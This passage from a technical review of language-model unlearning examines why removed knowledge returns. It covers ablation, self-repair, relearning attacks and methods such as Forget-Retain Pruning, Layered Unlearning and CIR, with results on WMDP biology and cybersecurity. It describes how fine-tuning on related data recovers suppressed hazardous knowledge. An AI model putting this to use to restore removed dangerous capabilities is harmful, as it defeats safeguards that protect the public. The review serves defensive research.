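LACUNA answers part of the question. The model stored the facts in a definite place, and all three methods missed it, so the methods themselves are imprecise for facts scattered over single weights.

Facts in ordinary models may still have no definite location. Chang and colleagues' shared neurons suggest this, and so does the way LACUNA was built. Boglioni and colleagues first tried giving each group 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, but neither model memorised the details well enough to use. Lack of room probably wasn't the reason, since 5 per cent of the 1B model was enough, and 2 per cent of the 7B model is more weights than that. Perhaps training has to change a fairly large share of a network to shape its answers reliably. If so, nothing in ordinary training, which can change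 every weight, would keep a fact compact. Boglioni and colleagues accept that dense models may not store memories very locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead.

Both problems are probably real, with their relative importance depending on the target. An isolated detail such as a phone number might well be stored in a specific place that better methods could find. A field like virology draws on reading, chemistry and general biology, so overlap would probably remain a problem even with perfect localisation.

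Two experiments could distinguish the explanations. The first would repeat LACUNA with groups of weights that overlap more and more, until the people to forget share most of their weights with the people to keep. If the oracle's advantage in the recovery test disappeared early, even precise localisation would be of little use in an ordinary model. If the advantage lasted, better localisation would be worth pursuing.

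The other would use an ordinary model and a localisation method that has already found planted facts. The researcher would ablate a growing share of the weights that the method ranks highest and run a held-out relearning test at each step, ablating the same number of random weights as a control. If ablating a small share were enough to stop the facts from returning while the model kept its other abilities, the knowledge was compact. If the facts stopped returning only once the model was badly damaged, the knowledge was probably spread out. Integrated gradients and the two pruning-based methods are candidates, since they did well in Chang and colleagues' tests. But Boglioni and colleagues did not try them on LACUNA, so it is unclear whether they would also find facts scattered across individual weights.

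## How does knowledge return after the located parts have been ablated?

If a localisation method finds the neurons that carry a piece of knowledge and a developer sets their weights to zero, those weights no longer hold anything to recover. RMU differs because shrinking one added vector recovers knowledge that is still in the model. After ablation, the knowledge can still return if other neurons learn it in later training, if other parts of the model can already supply it, or if the edit left traces of it elsewhere.

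### Other neurons learn the concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, observed a concept moving to new neurons. They fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked every neuron by how much its average activation differed between location names and other words, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained each model on the same task.

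The table gives F1 scores for names of all kinds. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
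| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In one DistilBERT run, the score on location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and was back at 0.941 after two passes. When Lo and colleagues targeted the names of people instead, the score on those names fell from 0.965 to 0.020 and returned to 0.947. In DistilGPT2, though, zeroing random neurons did more harm than zeroing the located ones, which makes it doubtful that the ranking had found the neurons the task depends on.

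The concept came back in somewhat earlier layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22 per cent of the neurons that responded strongly to location names, and layer 4 held 14 per cent. After retraining, the last layer held 9 per cent and layer 4 held 20 per cent. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift, while in GPT-2 the concept spread roughly evenly across the layers. Part of this change is probably due to the pruning, which had zeroed the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layers.

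Lo and colleagues also compared the five words that activated each neuron most before and after. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among others. After two passes its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they were a mix of place words and its original ones. Neurons that took up the pruned concept tended to be ones that had already represented something similar, though Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship is loose.

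The models could have learned the task again from the labelled location names in the retraining data, so their recovery is limited evidence of hidden knowledge. They recovered in two passes, which is not surprisingly fast given that the original fine-tuning took only three. The experiment does show that a network missing half its neurons can relearn a concept with the rest. This matters for hazardous knowledge because a developer who ablates the neurons for dangerous virology will want to keep the ones for ordinary virology, which are the most likely to take over the ablated neurons' role.

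### Later components make up for the loss

A model can also compensate for an ablation without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less.

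At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If one of these layers added 2 to the answer's logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

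Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect, now usually called self-repair, in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define it through a head's direct effect, the amount that its output itself adds to the logit of the correct next token:

*self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect*

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

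Some of it comes from the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. If *s* is the old length divided by the new one, then

*change in logit = (s − 1) × original logit + s × change in direct effect*

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and an *s* of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of the −0.5 expected without rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they call their measure directional rather than precise. For one head they studied closely, they looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The rest of the activations were scaled up on all of these tokens when the head's output was set to zero, and on 91 per cent of them when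 it was replaced with output from another text. Methods such as DEPN and selective pruning also set parts of the model to zero, so they may cause the same rescaling.

Another source of recovery is that later components stop counteracting the ablated one. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit of an answer, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer, but the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in a small model, no single neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

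A backup head that takes over a task can supply the missing answer itself. When recovery comes from rescaling or weaker suppression, the answer survives only if other components were already producing it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is mostly the release of brakes. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it is fully reversed. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

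*contribution = a + γλ*

If, for illustration, *a* = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, opposing the verdict, and +1 once the signal is gone. The same line describes the component before and after, so nothing has switched on. Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. But Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task, with a one-word answer, and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

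Knowledge may well return in the same model both because backup components take over and because other heads suppress it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads fell, until almost none was left by the tenth removal.

Backups are a problem for localisation because a score computed on the intact model tends to miss them. GPT-2 small has eight documented backups for three heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked all the other heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A random backup outranked a random non-backup head only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. This rose to 94 per cent when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were ablated. DEPN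 scores each neuron with all the others working, so it could miss backup neurons in the same way. A developer could score the neurons again after each round of ablation, though every round would risk further damage to the model.

These experiments ablated heads, layers or neurons while the model ran, and none tested unlearning, so the 70 per cent is not an estimate of how much hazardous knowledge would survive pruning. They do show why a model may lose less than a localisation score predicts.

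### The edit leaves traces elsewhere

Methods that rewrite a fact can also leave it recoverable, because they change only a few matrices. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered facts that ROME and similar edits had deleted, both by reading the models' inner layers and by rephrasing the question.

Both weaknesses follow from how ROME works. The new answer only has to score highest at the end of the network, so the logit lens may still show the old answer ranked first, or close to it, at an earlier layer. Because the edit is tied to one key, rephrasing the question can weaken it. A developer could train the model to score the old answer low at every layer and for many rephrasings, but this would cover only the layers and wordings used in training, and the fact might still be in the weights.

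### Pruning weights that harmless text does not use

The best evidence that ablation can resist relearning comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned unlearned models on either TOFU's retain set, its forget set, or both. They measured *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete without help. A model that needs the first 3 of 10 tokens to write the rest correctly scores 0.7.

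The strongest test was fine-tuning on both sets. The table shows extraction strength before and after this fine-tuning, and utility before it. All figures are averages over the three forget-set sizes. The table includes a stronger and a milder version of Forget-Retain Pruning.

| Method | 1B model: extraction | 1B: utility | 3B model: extraction | 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.064 → 0.082 | 0.658 |
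| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.054 → 0.755 | 0.664 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 → 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.195 → 0.553 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.082 → 0.281 | 0.663 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 → 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.187 → 0.443 | 0.589 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, stronger | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 | 0.068 → 0.147 | 0.499 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, milder | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.093 → 0.195 | 0.555 |

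In the first row, the control, models that had never seen the forgotten authors learned very little from the same fine-tuning, so nearly all of RMU's rise is recovery. Selective pruning did far better than RMU on the smaller model. On the larger one, its score rose by 0.257, more than NPO's, so zeroing located neurons isn't enough to protect a model.

### Why a silent input protects a weight

Chen and colleagues explain the resistance by how fine-tuning changes a weight. In a linear layer, the weight *W*ᵢⱼ multiplies input *x*ⱼ and adds the result to output *i*. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is therefore

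*∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ*

where *y*ᵢ is the output. If *x*ⱼ is zero on every text in the fine-tuning data, the derivative is zero too, however wrong the model's predictions are, and fine-tuning leaves the weight where it was.

Suppose pruning has changed a weight from 0.5 to 0, and its input *x*ⱼ is nonzero only on texts about an author the model was meant to forget. Training on texts about other authors gives *x*ⱼ = 0 and a derivative of zero, so the weight stays at zero. If an attacker adds a text about the forgotten author, for which *x*ⱼ is 2 and ∂*L*/∂*y*ᵢ is −0.3, the derivative is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, and training raises the weight.

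After selective pruning of the 1B model, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised extraction strength by 0.047, and adding the forget set raised it by 0.113. After the stronger version of Forget-Retain Pruning, the increases were 0.024 and 0.049.

The protection is only approximate even without forget data. Chen and colleagues note that the argument applies to one small training step at a time. As training changes earlier layers, an inactive input may become active. Few inputs are exactly zero to begin with, and common optimisers enlarge the updates to weights with small gradients, so a weak but steady input can still change a weight. The argument also covers only the pruned weights. Other weights can still learn the same thing, as Lo and colleagues found.

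### FRAG and Forget-Retain Pruning

To find suitable weights, Chen and colleagues run the original model on samples of both sets and record how strongly each input fires, *x*ᶠ on forget texts and *x*ʳ on retain texts. Each weight then gets two importance scores:

*F = |W| × xᶠ/xʳ*

*R = |W| × xʳ/xᶠ*

A tiny constant keeps the denominators above zero. Forget-Retain Pruning ranks the weights that feed each output in an MLP by

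*score = rank of F − β × rank of R + λ × rank of |W|*

and sets the top 3 per cent to zero. Here β sets how strongly the method protects the retain set, and λ how strongly it favours large weights. In a test on the 1B model, pruning by size alone or by |*W*| × *x*ᶠ/*x*ʳ alone reduced utility to zero, so combining ranks matters a good deal.

Chen and colleagues also turn the two scores into a predictor called FRAG, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap. It estimates how well any unlearned model will resist relearning, without running the fine-tuning. If *D* is the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, then

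*FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)*

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's input has an activation of 4 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and these values are reversed for the second, so *F* is (4, 0.25) and *R* is (0.25, 4). A method that changes only the first weight has *D* = (1, 0) and a FRAG of about 0.94. A method that changes both equally has *D* = (1, 1) and a FRAG of zero, even though it changes the weights more in total.

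Earlier work had proposed using that total distance to predict how much knowledge returns. Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on 30 usable models by measuring each one's rank correlation with how much the models regained. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by Forget-Retain Pruning, which uses the same importance scores as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Distance can mislead because a model's weights can move far without the model forgetting much. Chen and colleagues added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until the model had moved almost as far as it had under pruning. The noisy model had forgotten hardly anything, so fine-tuning had little to recover. Its FRAG score was 0.4, compared with 9.2 for the pruned model.

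FRAG mostly separates pruning from methods that change all the weights a little. It can't reliably rank those other methods against each other. On the 1B model it scored RMU slightly above NPO, although RMU regained three times as much knowledge. FRAG's correlation with recovery also depends on the importance measure. When Chen and colleagues used Fisher information, the measure in SSD, the correlation on the 15 smaller models went from −0.92 to +0.57, so higher scores went with more recovery. With integrated gradients, the kind of score DEPN uses, the correlation was −0.84.

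### What the resistance costs

The stronger version of Forget-Retain Pruning lowered utility on the 1B model to 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the model that never saw the forget set. Zeroing more weights lowers utility further. In one sweep, increasing the share of MLP weights zeroed from 0.5 to 10 per cent cut extraction strength from 0.163 to 0.038 and utility from 0.544 to 0.143.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared models of equal utility. With utility at about 0.52 on the 1B model, extraction strength rose by between 0.279 and 0.486 for RMU, depending on the size of the forget set, and by between 0.086 and 0.156 for Forget-Retain Pruning. Forget-Retain Pruning thus has a clear advantage over RMU, but its advantage over other methods is smaller. On the 1B model, its milder version has about the same utility as selective pruning, and extraction strength rose by 0.102 for the milder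 version and 0.113 for selective pruning. On the 3B model, the increases were 0.102 for the milder version and 0.257 for selective pruning, though the milder version also had somewhat lower utility.

NPO can also come close to Forget-Retain Pruning. In a separate set of tests on the 1B model, Chen and colleagues used a different NPO model, whose score rose by 0.052 after the strongest fine-tuning, compared with 0.058 for Forget-Retain Pruning. The pruned model ended slightly lower, at 0.120 against 0.137, but its utility before fine-tuning was also lower, at 0.405 compared with NPO's 0.568. The pruned model had the lowest final score of the unlearned models in all eight fine-tuning variants that recovered a meaningful amount of knowledge.

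Longer fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. After ten passes over both sets, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for Forget-Retain Pruning. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.365 from the same data. The pruned model's much higher score suggests that pruning had left a good part of the answers in its weights.

The test on hazardous knowledge from pretraining was easier because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only on retain data. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity before and after this fine-tuning, and on MMLU before it.

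| Method | Zephyr-7B: WMDP | Zephyr-7B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B: WMDP | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.6 → 43.0 | 58.6 | 58.3 → 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 27.0 → 42.4 | 57.4 | 47.9 → 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Selective pruning | 41.4 → 40.7 | 57.2 | 51.5 → 51.3 | 76.4 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 34.4 → 37.6 | 53.3 | 42.9 → 41.7 | 66.8 |

Models pruned by either method regained little knowledge, but they had lost little to begin with. Selective pruning lowered Zephyr's score by only three points. Forget-Retain Pruning left Qwen's score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by 12 points. Fine-tuning on retain data is also the kind of retraining that pruning should withstand, according to the silent-input argument. A held-out relearning test that included cybersecurity questions in the fine-tuning would make many of the protected inputs fire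 again.

A smaller check used news articles and Llama-2-7B, again with retain data only. The score rose by 0.067 for Forget-Retain Pruning, which had a utility of 0.379, by 0.072 for selective pruning, which had a utility of 0.432, and by 0.205 for RMU, which had a utility of 0.496.

### Direct tests and inferences

Researchers have measured recovery directly for selective pruning and for ROME and similar edits. LACUNA adds measurements for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, whose models leaked planted details about some people after fine-tuning on details about others. For DEPN, AurA, ProFS and DINM, the evidence for recovery comes from studies of similar methods. Sondej and Yang, for example, cite Lo and colleagues for the claim that models can quickly relearn ablated concepts.

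| Method | What it does to the weights | Closest direct evidence | Status of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPN | Zeroes a few hundred neurons | Lo and colleagues; selective pruning | Inferred |
| AurA | Turns down neurons that detect toxic text | Lo and colleagues | Inferred |
| ProFS | Stops MLPs from writing along chosen directions | Self-repair; Lo and colleagues | Inferred, more loosely |
| DINM | Retrains one MLP matrix | ROME; LUNAR | Inferred |

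The inference is strongest for DEPN, which zeroes neurons as Lo and colleagues did. DEPN zeroed only about 0.5 per cent of BERT's MLP neurons, while Lo and colleagues zeroed half of each network, so far more neurons remain to take over. However, a phone number is harder to relearn than a concept because its digits can't be inferred from other text. If a number came back after fine-tuning on unrelated emails, the model must still have stored it after the ablation.

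AurA should be easier to reverse than zeroing, because most of the neurons it turns down still fire and write in their old directions. Fine-tuning on toxic text would only have to turn them up again. With ProFS, further training could restore the blocked directions in the edited matrices. The parts of the model that ProFS leaves alone might also compensate for the loss, as in the self-repair studies, though those studies ablated components rather than directions in the weights.

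DINM deletes nothing, so studies of pruning have little bearing on it. LUNAR is more comparable because it also retrains a single MLP matrix. Someone with the weights could partly undo LUNAR's change by subtracting one direction. A researcher could check whether DINM's change is as simple by comparing the matrix before and after the edit.

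## What explains the reversals, and do methods built on the explanations resist them?

Retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts often brings back others that the new training data never mention. The retrained and recovered facts must therefore share something that unlearning changed and retraining changed back. Researchers have proposed four explanations: a single mechanism that suppresses every fact, accidental damage to general knowledge, too small a change to the weights, and a change confined to the directions in which activations vary most. Each has led to a method that should make forgetting last if the explanation is right.

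### A shared inhibitor

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unlearning leaves the facts in place and adds an *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses them in certain contexts. RMU's added vector would be an example. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, retraining on a few of the facts removes it and makes the rest accessible again.

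To test this, they designed Layered Unlearning, which tries to build several inhibitors instead of one. It splits the forget set at random into parts, say A, B and C, and runs an existing unlearning method three times:

1. Forget A, while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Forget A and B, while training it to keep C.
3. Forget all three.

The first stage can't use an inhibitor for the whole topic, because that would also suppress B and C. If the hypothesis is right, the model ends up with one inhibitor for A alone, one for A and B, and one for all three. Retraining on B removes the last two but leaves the first, so A stays suppressed. Retraining on A removes all three. The facts forgotten first should therefore stay forgotten when the model is retrained on the others, but retraining on the first facts should bring the others back.

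This happened in a small classifier of points on a plane. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93 per cent after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30 per cent after Layered Unlearning. Retraining on A restored accuracy on B almost completely after either method. In a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of three symbols, Layered Unlearning protected each set against retraining on the other. When Qian and colleagues moved the layered model's attention weights into the ordinary unlearned model, that model gained most of the protection.

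They also tried the method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, retraining on either multiple-choice questions or prose about the same facts. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a part of the forget set that was not used for retraining.

| Retrained on → tested on | Questions: RMU | Questions: layered RMU | Prose: RMU | Prose: layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| B → A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
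| C → B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| A → B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| B → C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |
| A → C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |

The first three rows show the expected barrier, but the last two show that C became easier to recover than under plain RMU. Over all six rows, layering lowered the average from 42.5 to 38.5 per cent with questions, but only from 47.3 to 46.5 with prose. Against prose, the stronger attack, layering mostly moved the weakness from one part of the forget set to another. It worked better with SimNPO, lowering the average by about nine points with either kind of data.

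The one-way pattern is good evidence for the inhibitor hypothesis, because the parts are random samples of one topic and their order shouldn't matter if the topic alone explained the results. But A goes through three rounds of unlearning and C only one, so the pattern may just reflect A being unlearned more strongly. Qian and colleagues reply that ordinary unlearning doesn't find the same solutions however long it runs.

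The method is also hard to scale. The model has to tell each part from every other, which for ten parts would mean 45 pairs. The developer also has to tune each stage. Qian and colleagues accepted models that had lost up to 10 per cent of their accuracy on retained material.

### Damage to general representations

Sondej and Yang attribute the reversals to unlearning that damages what harmful and harmless facts have in common. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what a capital is, or by forgetting that "is" calls for an answer. They computed the weight change that would unlearn this fact in Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The cosine similarity was 0.84, which they describe as unlearning Madrid 84 per cent as strongly as Paris.

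That description is too strong, because the comparison covered only the directions of two possible updates and involved no unlearning, as Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) explain in *RepSelect*. The same test gave a similarity of 0.54 for the Paris fact in German and 0.04 in Portuguese. So the update depends a good deal on the wording, and a developer might have to unlearn the fact in each language separately.

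A small example shows how such overlap could make unlearning reversible. Suppose a layer has one output, which measures how strongly the model supports the right answer. Its input activation is (2, 1, 0) for the Paris fact and (2, 0, 1) for the Madrid fact, where the first number represents what the two facts share. Unlearning Paris changes the weights by −(2, 1, 0), which lowers the output for Paris by 2² + 1² = 5 and the output for Madrid by 2 × 2 = 4.

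Someone then fine-tunes the model on Madrid alone until the output for Madrid is back to normal. This adds 0.8 × (2, 0, 1) to the weights, which also raises the output for Paris by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Paris therefore regains 3.2 of the 5 it lost, although it was not in the training data. If unlearning had instead changed the weights by −5 × (0, 1, 0), Paris would still have lost 5 but Madrid would have lost nothing, so fine-tuning on Madrid would not have changed the weights.

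Sondej and Yang looked for this pattern in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning. They divided each run at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that came after that point and left the earlier forgetting in place. Deeb and Roger had allowed a 5 per cent loss of retained ability, which on this account explains why they saw almost no robustness. But Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error on those 50 runs, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so other models or methods may have a different threshold or none.

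### Masking the harmful changes: MUDMAN

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang, Kniejski and Windys, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, introduced a method meant to prevent this damage weight by weight. MUDMAN changes a weight only if unlearning and training on the retain set would both change it in the same direction. If unlearning would change three weights by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, and training on the retain set would change them by +0.1, +0.4 and +0.2, MUDMAN changes the first and third weights and leaves the second alone. It also keeps the size of the unlearning updates constant.

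MUDMAN combines this masking with meta-learning, which TAR had already used. During training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to bring the knowledge back, and uses the result to train the real model to resist such attempts. MUDMAN's developers report that it outperformed TAR by 40 per cent. TAR was a weak baseline in one respect, because Che and colleagues had found that it badly damaged the model's general abilities.

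The MUDMAN paper also lists techniques that failed in its experiments, including ablating neurons and weights. Ablation's results depend heavily on how the developer chooses the weights, so these failures don't rule it out. Forget-Retain Pruning, for example, later resisted relearning better than most methods that train all the weights.

### How CIR removes what facts have in common

Masking single weights proved too fine-grained. A layer's weight change is the product of two vectors, the activation entering the layer and the gradient at its output, which shows how the output should change, so damage falls along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. In the Paris example, Sondej and Yang found that masking single weights left unwanted damage equal to 33 per cent of the wanted effect, compared with 5 per cent when they masked whole rows and columns.

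Even a single entry of an activation can help to encode several unrelated things, so their next method, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), removes directions instead of entries. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model. For each MLP module, record the activation that enters it and the gradient at its output.
2. Compute the average activation and the principal components around it. Do the same for the gradients.
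3. On the next pass, subtract from each activation its component along the average and then its components along the 24 largest principal components. For gradients, use the 36 largest.
4. Multiply the two cleaned vectors and change the weights accordingly.
5. Recompute the averages and components after every pass, because they drift as the model changes.

In symbols, if *a* and *g* are an activation and a gradient that have already lost their components along the average, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ are the principal components, the update is

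*ΔW = −(learning rate) × g_clean a_cleanᵀ*

*a_clean = a − Σ (a·pᵢ) pᵢ,  g_clean = g − Σ (g·qⱼ) qⱼ*

The assumption is that whatever recurs across many texts is general and the rest belongs to particular facts. In the two-fact example, removing the shared first number would shrink the activation for Paris from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Results were similar for any number of components from 12 to 48.

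### Why CIR breaks MLP outputs

CIR can work with any unlearning loss. Losses that lower the right answer's output score stopped the model from recalling the answer but not from recognising it among four choices. Losses on intermediate activations prevented both, so Sondej and Yang started from circuit breakers and made two changes.

In the earlier three-number example, a model can lower the cosine in the circuit-breaker loss by changing (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 10), which leaves the old content intact. Sondej and Yang replace the cosine with the dot product, which stays at 5 after this change. Adding the new vector therefore doesn't lower the loss, and training has to reduce the old content itself.

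They also apply the loss to the output of each MLP, before it joins the residual stream. Facts seem to be stored mainly in the MLPs, while the stream also contains what attention has written. With *m* for the current output and *m*₀ for the original one, the MLP-breaking loss is

*loss = ReLU(m·m₀) / average of ‖m₀‖²*

The division stops later layers from dominating because their output vectors are longer. Using the MLP outputs instead of the residual stream improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40 per cent. Of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 6 to 12 worked best.

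### What CIR achieved in its developers' tests

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with a held-out relearning test. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Under the same limit, circuit breakers and GradDiff lowered accuracy by one point at most, so Sondej and Yang allowed those two methods a 3 per cent rise in loss.

The reported size of the advantage differs between versions of the paper. The abstract of the latest version, from November 2025, puts CIR's reduction in accuracy after relearning at over 30 times that of circuit breakers. The results section gives 80 times for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. The abstract that Sondej and Yang published at the NeurIPS conference gives 30 times for biology and 6 times for cybersecurity. These ratios are sensitive to small changes because circuit breakers barely reduced accuracy. If they had reduced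 it by half a point instead of one, the ratio would have doubled.

The test set was also small. The final results use 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and retraining on four-fifths of them leaves only about 22 and 33 for the last measurement. Unlearning each fact took less than three seconds of computing, but Sondej and Yang say real safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that good forget sets for those facts do not exist. They also expected trouble with behaviours such as deception, because the activations behind a behaviour recur in many texts and CIR might discard them as general.

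### How far the weights move

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) look at the size of the change instead of its content. In their image-classifier experiment, described earlier, fine-tuning on the retained images alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50 per cent to nearly 100.

Two properties of the weights predicted which unlearned classifiers would resist. One was the straight-line distance from the original weights. The other was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models that lie between the two:

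*θ(t) = (1 − t) × original weights + t × unlearned weights*

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, this traces a line from one model to the other. The models are connected if the loss stays low along the whole line. If the loss is 0.2 at both ends and 0.25 halfway, they are connected, and fine-tuning may easily move the unlearned model back to the original. If the loss is 2.0 halfway, a barrier separates them. Siddiqui and colleagues built methods that push the unlearned model away from the original in weight space, and report that these resisted relearning best among the methods they compared.

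This explanation fits the finding that 4-bit rounding can undo small weight changes. It has worked less well as a general rule for language models, where Chen and colleagues found that FRAG was a better predictor than distance.

### Change along the dominant components

Xiao and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain their finding that unlearning mostly moves activations along the largest principal components, where relearning easily reverses the change. Unlearning changes the activations most where they vary most, and after *T* steps of relearning, the share of the change along component *k* that has been reversed is about

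*recovery ratio = 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)*

where σ_k² is the variance along that component and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c*σ² is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one. After five steps, relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the first change and 5 per cent of the second. On this formula alone, an attacker could reverse the second change just as fully by training 100 times as long. Xiao and colleagues have a further argument that he could not, because the training signals along minor components differ from text to text and average out.

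The approximation has limits. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, models ruined by 100 large unlearning updates never recovered, and their dominant directions were permanently rotated. So a large enough change along dominant components can last, although in that case it destroyed the model.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average and the largest components from each activation before calculating an RMU or MLP-breaking loss, so the loss ignores them. CIR cleans the update after the loss calculation, so the two methods can be combined. Xiao and colleagues tried all the combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes their study an independent test of CIR. These are their results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, in per cent. The original model scored 57.6 on these questions and 65.1 on MMLU.

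| Method | Rise in Wikipedia loss | MMLU | Unlearned | Retrained on other facts | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 20.7 | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90 |
| RMU + MCU | 20.2 | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 87 |
| RMU + CIR | 0.6 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 0.6 | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 45 |
| MLP breaking | 13.2 | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 10.5 | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 82 |
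| MLP breaking + CIR | 0.1 | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 0.1 | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18 |

CIR almost eliminated the damage to the model, and with the MLP-breaking loss it halved the share regained. The 31.6 per cent in the last row is impressive for a model with its general knowledge intact, since it is not far above guessing.

MCU by itself did little, which is awkward for a method meant to follow directly from the theory. My best guess is that this is because a weight change is built from two vectors and MCU cleans only one of them, the signal at the layer's output. The other, the activation entering the layer, still contains everything the facts share. The evidence from RepSelect below also suggests this explanation.

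The biology results are less encouraging for CIR. When RMU was used, retraining brought the model back to 47.6 per cent with CIR and 49.8 per cent without it. CIR hardly affected recovery in this case, though it did protect the model's utility (MMLU was 63.7 with CIR and 45.5 without it).

### RepSelect

Sondej and colleagues built RepSelect, the successor to CIR, around a claim close to that of Xiao and colleagues, that unlearning changes the weights along the same directions as an attacker does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set data and measured the weight change within the largest components they analysed. The top 50 components accounted for 34 per cent of that change. The share was 33 to 41 per cent for existing unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect.

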